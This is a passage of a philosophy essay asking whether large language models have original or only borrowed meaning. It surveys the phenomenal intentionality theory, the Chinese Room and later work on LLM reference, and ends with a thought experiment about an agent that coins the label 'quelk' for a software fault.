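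Krzanowski could reply that the copyist's beliefs about ink and owls get their content from a lifetime of forming and correcting beliefs, not from experience. That may be so, but the example can't show it, because the copyist has had both. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes bare experiential awareness from the self-consciousness of someone who commits to a view of how things are and revises it in the light of reasons. The copyist has both kinds when it comes to the ink. A better test would be a creature that had only ever had one experience, such as seeing a patch of red. Horgan and Tienson think that even the experience of red, considered on its own, presents red as a property of an object, but the hieroglyph example can't settle whether they are right.

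The example does raise the problem that a conscious machine's experiences might have nothing to do with what its sentences are about. Suppose an LLM had a faint feeling whenever a token fitted the ones before it, a bit like hearing a tune end on the right note. It could have that feeling while writing "The Seine flows through Paris" without any experience of rivers or cities. If its experiences were about anything, they might be about patterns of tokens. On the phenomenal theory, the LLM would mean something by what it wrote only if it consciously understood the sentence, or if its states were connected in the right way with suitable experiences.

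### Waiting for a verdict on consciousness

On the strong version of the theory, an LLM that has never had an experience has no thoughts at all. Most moderate versions give the same result, since such an LLM has no conscious states to supply its other states with content. Kriegel's version might allow it some content, because nothing in his account of unconscious states obviously prevents an ideal interpreter from ascribing content to an unconscious machine. But that content would depend on the interpreter's experiences, so it would still be derived. On all these versions, whether an LLM has original intentionality depends on whether it is conscious, and finding a map of an Othello board in its activations, or separate stores of information for two names, wouldn't settle that.

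Someone who thinks that LLMs represent the world without being conscious need not accept the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia formulates the theory's strong and moderate versions as claims about all actual intentional states, so both are false if an unconscious LLM's activations represent things. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from human experience, so a critic can ask why the theory should also apply to machines. The theory is also compatible with consciousness being a matter of functional organisation, in which case a machine with the right organisation would have both experiences and original intentionality.

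*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers have no definitive test for consciousness in machines. They often check whether a system meets conditions taken from theories of human consciousness. Recurrent processing theory requires signals to loop back through a network, which doesn't happen within a single pass through an LLM. *Passing the Turing Test* (2025) assessed GPT-4.5 on five dimensions, with criteria from integrated information theory and global workspace theory. Scientific American reports that the two dominant theories lead to opposite conclusions about machines, so the choice of theory matters. Other researchers test whether models can detect their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) allows that its results might be evidence of access consciousness, which means having information available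 for reasoning and report, but not that there is anything it is like to be the model. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that present LLMs aren't conscious because they are too close to systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs and that no falsifiable, non-trivial theory could count as conscious. He suggests that LLMs lack consciousness because they lack continual learning.

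A phenomenal theorist can't use all of these methods. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) says that on many theories, a conscious system must have a model of the world, and that on higher-order theories it must represent its own mental states. To test an LLM for either, we would first have to establish that its activations represent the world or the LLM itself. But on the phenomenal theory, we can't establish that until we know whether the LLM is conscious. The theorist could ask instead whether the activations *track* the world, which researchers can test with probes. She would then have to explain why tracking, which she thinks isn't enough for aboutness, should be a sign of consciousness. Looping signals and continual learning avoid this problem, because engineers can look for them without deciding what any of the machine's states are about.

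## Is the meaning in an artificial system borrowed from people?

We may not need to know whether a machine is conscious to find out where its meaning comes from. No premise of Searle's Chinese Room argument mentions consciousness, yet he concludes that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. If he is right, everything in an LLM, like the lettering on a map, has meaning only because people give it meaning.

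### The Chinese Room

Searle took his example from Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, the program prints "No", although the story never mentions it. The program can answer because it contains general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story.

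Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing some back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains information about restaurants, the second a story and the third questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands.

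The argument has three premises:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. He understands no Chinese.

So running the program isn't enough to understand Chinese. The rules could be those of any program, so a better program wouldn't help. To run an LLM, Searle might have to do billions of multiplications by hand for every word, and he would know no more Chinese afterward.

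Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They said that the man is only part of the system that runs the program, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply may say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to believe that the second system understands is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

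Searle is right that the reply gives no independent reason to believe in a second understander. But memorising the rules doesn't prove there isn't one. A computer can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console can freeze while the computer keeps working normally. So something can be true of the console and false of the computer, even though the console is only part of what the computer is doing. In the same way, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing he is running understands it. When Searle says what the Chinese system knows, he seems to be describing the man again.

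The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this concedes his main claim, since it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

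That conclusion depends on the man being able to tell what the symbols are about. If a symbol is about hamburgers partly because of its connection with hamburgers outside the robot, someone who sees only the symbol would have trouble telling that it is about hamburgers. Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O and not to XYZ, even though he couldn't discover this by introspection.

### What the argument leaves open

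Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that we are thinking machines, and that an artificial one with a nervous system enough like ours could think too. A different chemistry might also work, but he treats that as a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He agrees that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because that includes us. He denies only that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

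A teleosemanticist can accept this, because a program doesn't include its own history. Suppose an accident in a chip factory produced a machine with the same weights as an LLM. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* considers an accidental copy like this, modelled on Swampman, and concludes that it wouldn't be telling anyone truths. A teleosemanticist could likewise say that the trained LLM has states with functions and the copy has none, although both run the same program.

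Searle also argues that imitating the brain more closely wouldn't make a computer understand. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, so that the water flows in the pattern of a Chinese speaker's neurons. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If he is right, reproducing the pattern isn't enough for understanding, but the example doesn't show whether a history of learning could supply what is missing.

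If one condition for meaning isn't enough by itself, it also doesn't follow that whatever is missing comes from programmers and users.

### Does a chatbot's text mean anything?

On Searle's view, a chatbot's sentences can at least borrow a meaning from English speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even this. They agree that English sentences have conventional meanings, but they argue that a sentence a chatbot produces on a particular occasion has a literal meaning only if it is produced with the right intentions, and that LLMs have no such intentions.

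Their evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a piece of sports equipment, and everybody else can see this and assumes she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her remark false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whether the speaker means tall for a five-year-old. They then extend the argument to all words, since a string of letters has no meaning on its own. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intentions determine which convention she is following.

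Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can outweigh her audience's interpretation when the two conflict. It leaves open whether something else could settle the meaning if there were no intention. If an LLM writes "A bat is stuck in the window" in a story about a cricket match, the rest of the story may settle whether the sentence is about an animal or a cricket bat. Even if nothing settles it, the sentence can still only mean one or the other.

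For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require anyone to think about conventions while speaking. The intentions can be implicit, which means roughly that a thought inside the speaker explains her words. They give several reasons why LLMs lack even these:

- The software splits text into tokens that needn't match units of meaning, and it encodes "bat" in the same way in every sentence.
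- The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its data as language.
- Training teaches the network only to predict tokens, so it has no memories of New York to consult when someone asks for directions there.

The point about "bat" is true only where the text enters the network, since later layers represent the word differently in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. The point about memories is also doubtful on their own account of implicit belief, which requires internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something very like this when they probed the Llama-2 models for the locations of places. Their results don't prove that the models have beliefs about places, but we can't rule such beliefs out by describing how training works.

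### Inherited meaning

If an author writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and the page blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's meaning derivative, and in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* they use the example to explain how a machine without intentions could produce meaningful text.

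LLMs also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can inherit a meaning too. Suppose a program takes the sentence about Shakespeare and swaps in another name at random. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because its words come from human text and its structure from a human sentence. A program that picked every word at random could produce the sentence about Shakespeare only by a fluke, as the wind might blow sand into the shape of words. LLMs differ from this second program because they reliably produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish.

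This explains the meaning of most of what an LLM writes without attributing any intentions to it, which is a good reason to doubt Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. It is less clear how the explanation handles ambiguity. A photocopied "bat" has one original, whereas an LLM's "bat" has a great many, some referring to the animal and some to the cricket bat. The natural answer is that the LLM's word inherits the meaning of the originals that made it likely in this context, but someone would have to work out how to identify those originals.

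Names that an LLM makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so it can't have copied anyone else's names for them.

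Perhaps the names get their meaning from someone's intentions, even if not from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and find a problem with each:

- Raters: a model that had never had feedback from human raters could probably invent names just as well.
- Developers: one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the new names referred to things in one case and not in the other.
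- Users: a random process might happen to produce the prompt.
- Readers: if a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and came only before wet days, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have used the word "rain".

Lederman and Mahowald think the readers are the most promising of the four. But if LLMs have beliefs and intentions, the problem disappears, because an LLM can then introduce a name as people do. They therefore regard invented names as some evidence for interpretationism about LLMs, though they accept that one could deny the names refer to anything.

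The name "Marion Starlight" could instead get its reference from words that already had one, through a familiar convention for introducing labels. Suppose a letting agency's software fills in a lease with "Ana Ruiz, hereafter 'the Tenant'". From then on, "the Tenant" refers to Ana, even if nobody at the agency has heard of her. GPT-4's description of Starlight could play the same role as "Ana Ruiz" in the lease, since it consists of old words that pick out Robespierre. But this works only if the text somehow indicates what the new name stands for.

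### Chains of names and designers' intentions

According to Kripke, we can refer to people we know almost nothing about. A man whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Einstein. Steffen Koch argues that LLMs inherit the reference of names through such chains, since developers build them to use words the way they are used in the training texts.

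Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as before. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides to call his pet aardvark that hasn't continued the chain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen, who think an LLM can refer to Napoleon if it belongs to a community that uses the name to do so. But the aardvark's owner intends to use the name for something else, and an LLM usually doesn't. It uses "Napoleon" in connection with Waterloo and Josephine, as people do. That pattern might be enough to show that it is carrying on the old use, even if it has no intention to do so.

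*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's argument for another reason. It claims that an LLM doesn't process its training texts as sentences, but only as data about which words follow which, just as someone could count the "ands" in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. Part of the evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is a questionable source. The comparison also leaves out that training, unlike counting, produces a system that uses "Kant" much as people do when they talk about Kant. The paper itself allows that such a system has "implicitly internalized a semantics".

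The paper itself proposes that LLMs' sentences are true or false because of what their designers intended. In its example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and a bank's computer sends them a "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet the name refers to whichever of them filled in the form. A thermostat that shows 70.3 degrees likewise displays a truth because its designers made it to do that, and the designers of ChatGPT made it to give true answers.

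This is a sensible account of a chatbot's answers, and it explicitly makes their meaning derived. It implies that the two teams' identical models differ in meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. But that is no odder than the change in meaning when Dennett's coin detector is moved to Panama.

### Using a language without having thoughts

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks that LLMs may be able to use language meaningfully even if they have no mental states with content. He starts with Gareth Evans's account of names, on which a community shares a body of information that it associates with each name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add information about it. Consumers only draw on what the producers have supplied, as all of us do with Aristotle, but they still use the name properly. Grindrod suggests that LLMs are consumers of every name they use. (Evans thought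 that a user must also intend to join in the practice, and Grindrod drops this condition.)

Ruth Millikan's theory gives Grindrod a second argument. She thinks words survive, roughly as beavers' splashes do, because both sides benefit when speakers use them and hearers respond in a certain way. On her view, what a word means on a given occasion depends on this history, not on what is in the speaker's mind. An ant that traces "Paris" in the sand does so by coincidence, so the word's history doesn't explain the shape. An LLM produces "Paris" because its training made it sensitive to how people have used the word, so Grindrod thinks its "Paris" belongs to the same history as ours.

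Both arguments concern words, so they leave open whether anything inside the LLM has content, and Grindrod doesn't claim otherwise. He turns to theories of language partly because he thinks theories of mental content imply that a network that has only learned to predict text has no such content, although Goldstein and Levinstein disagree. He also doubts that later training changes this, because it contributes relatively little to how well LLMs perform. That seems a poor reason, since training that adds little to a model's abilities could still greatly change what those abilities are directed at.

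If Grindrod is right, an LLM's meanings are borrowed, but only in the way ours are when we talk about Aristotle. However, we are also producers of other names, which he thinks an LLM never is.

### Are our own meanings borrowed too?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this debate starts in the wrong place. They say we know that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, and that we are surer of this than of any theory of reference. They give no weight to the Chinese Room, because people's reactions to a strange story are weaker evidence than billions of real conversations in which users find that ChatGPT understands them.

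*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* replies that even consistent dialogue with a system doesn't show that users are right about what they attribute to it. Such dialogue may just strengthen the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot. This is people's tendency to see more understanding in a program than its workings justify. The fact that users attribute intentionality to ChatGPT doesn't count against Searle either, because he had already agreed that we would find it "irresistible" to do so with a robot that behaved just like us, as long as we knew nothing more about it.

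In a separate reply to the charge that ChatGPT has only derived intentionality, Cappelen and Dever argue that human intentionality may be derived too. When Alex thinks to herself, "Quarks come in three colors", her thought is about quarks because the sentence, which she learned from other people, was already about quarks. Her visual system represents what it does because of natural selection, which also lies outside her, though what she sees may seem to have a content of its own. Since we don't conclude from this that Alex has no beliefs, Cappelen and Dever see no reason to conclude that ChatGPT has none. They hold that the case for intrinsic intentionality is as strong for LLMs as for us.

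In the quark example, Alex believes that quarks come in three colors even though she owes that content to physicists, so a state can be a belief and still have borrowed content. This is a problem for the argument that LLMs can't think simply because their meanings come from us. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, comes close to making this argument when she suggests that it may make no sense to say that LLMs think if they lack original intentionality.

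But the example of vision fails for the same reason as Dennett's appeal to natural selection. Natural selection isn't a thinker and has no content to borrow. Alex therefore has some original content, even if her thoughts about quarks have none. To show that an LLM is in the same position, we would need a case in which it means something that nobody meant before. Cappelen and Dever point out that an LLM can choose a new meaning for a word if someone asks it to, but then a person's request is part of the explanation.

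### A name for a bug

Suppose an LLM agent maintains an online shop's software at night. It discovers that a few customers have paid twice, and by running tests it finds that this happens when an order arrives within a second of midnight. It can't repair the fault yet, so it writes "quelk" in a notes file, next to the numbers of the affected orders and the name of a test that triggers the fault. It doesn't define the word. The file is the agent's only record of previous nights, and no person opens it. Over the next week the agent refunds two customers whose orders it has marked "quelk", and it postpones an update "until quelk is gone".

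Computers often invent labels. An operating system gives every running program a number and later uses that number to stop the right one, and nobody takes this as a sign of thought. So the fact that the agent made up a label and acted on it isn't enough to show thought. But programmers decided in advance what the operating system's numbers would stand for, and nobody did that for "quelk".

| View | "Quelk" before anyone reads it | Do sensors, tools and memory matter? |
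|---|---|---|
| Searle | a shape that leads to other shapes | no |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | meaningless, unless a thought about the fault explains it | only if they help to provide such a thought |
| Inherited meaning | meaningless, since there is nothing to copy | no |
| Interpretationism | a name for the fault, if beliefs about the fault explain what the agent does | yes, they give the agent more to do |
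| Koch | at best, the start of a new chain | yes, they connect the agent with the fault |
| Designers' intentions | a name for the fault, if the designers wanted the notes to record faults | only as part of the design |
| Grindrod | a name, if the agent can be a producer | yes, tools could make it one |
| Cappelen and Dever | a name for the fault, as it would be in an engineer's notes | no, they already credit ChatGPT with meaning |

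Tracing the meaning back to people is harder in this case than in that of Marion Starlight. Nobody asked the agent for a new name, and no description in existing words gives "quelk" its reference. Nobody has read the file either. If an engineer later opens it and takes "quelk" for the name of a supplier, she will be unable to make sense of the refunds, and the agent will go on using the label as before.

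The remaining possibility is that the meaning comes from the designers. They may have intended the agent's labels to stand for whatever faults it found, much as the makers of a thermometer intend it to show temperatures that nobody has thought of. But the makers of a thermometer decide in advance which reading goes with which temperature, whereas the agent's designers didn't decide that "quelk" would stand for the midnight fault rather than some other fault. The agent's actions made that connection, so even if the designers' intention is necessary, the agent's contribution is more important.

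Millikan's theory can explain how a new label might have content. A bee can dance for a flower bed that no bee has visited before, because the dance follows a rule that has worked for other flower beds. Suppose training favoured agents whose labels corresponded to particular faults, because such labels helped them deal with those faults later. "Quelk" would then have the function of corresponding to the midnight fault, even though it is new. If the agent put the label on an order whose customer had clicked "Pay" twice, the label would be wrong, even if nobody noticed. The label's content would not be borrowed from another thinker, because the standard for applying it correctly comes from the agent's training and its dealings with the fault.

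The fault is in the software, so the agent needs no camera to make direct contact with it, only a test that triggers it. Sensors would matter more if the label were for a dent in a delivery van. The tools let the agent return to the fault, learn more about it and add this to the notes, as one of Evans's producers would. An LLM that had only read about the fault in a report would be a consumer.

Memory matters because without the notes there would be no later use for the label to guide. One reply to the objection that the file is only a notebook, like Otto's, is that Otto writes in English and "quelk" isn't an English word.

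Searle would object that he could run the agent's program himself, writing "quelk" when the rules told him to, and never learn that there was a shop. As with the robot, this shows only that he doesn't know what the label is about. The label could still be about something. But he could also say that "quelk" only causes the refunds, as the operating system's number causes a program to stop. To answer him, we would need evidence beyond the refunds that something in the agent represents the fault.

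A critic might say instead that the agent's meaning is still borrowed, because the agent learned about orders and payments from human text. But an engineer learned about them from other people too. If she found the fault and called it "quelk", we wouldn't say her teachers had given the word its meaning, since they had never heard of the fault. The people whose text trained the agent hadn't heard of it either, so if the agent's "quelk" means anything before someone reads it, they didn't give it that meaning.
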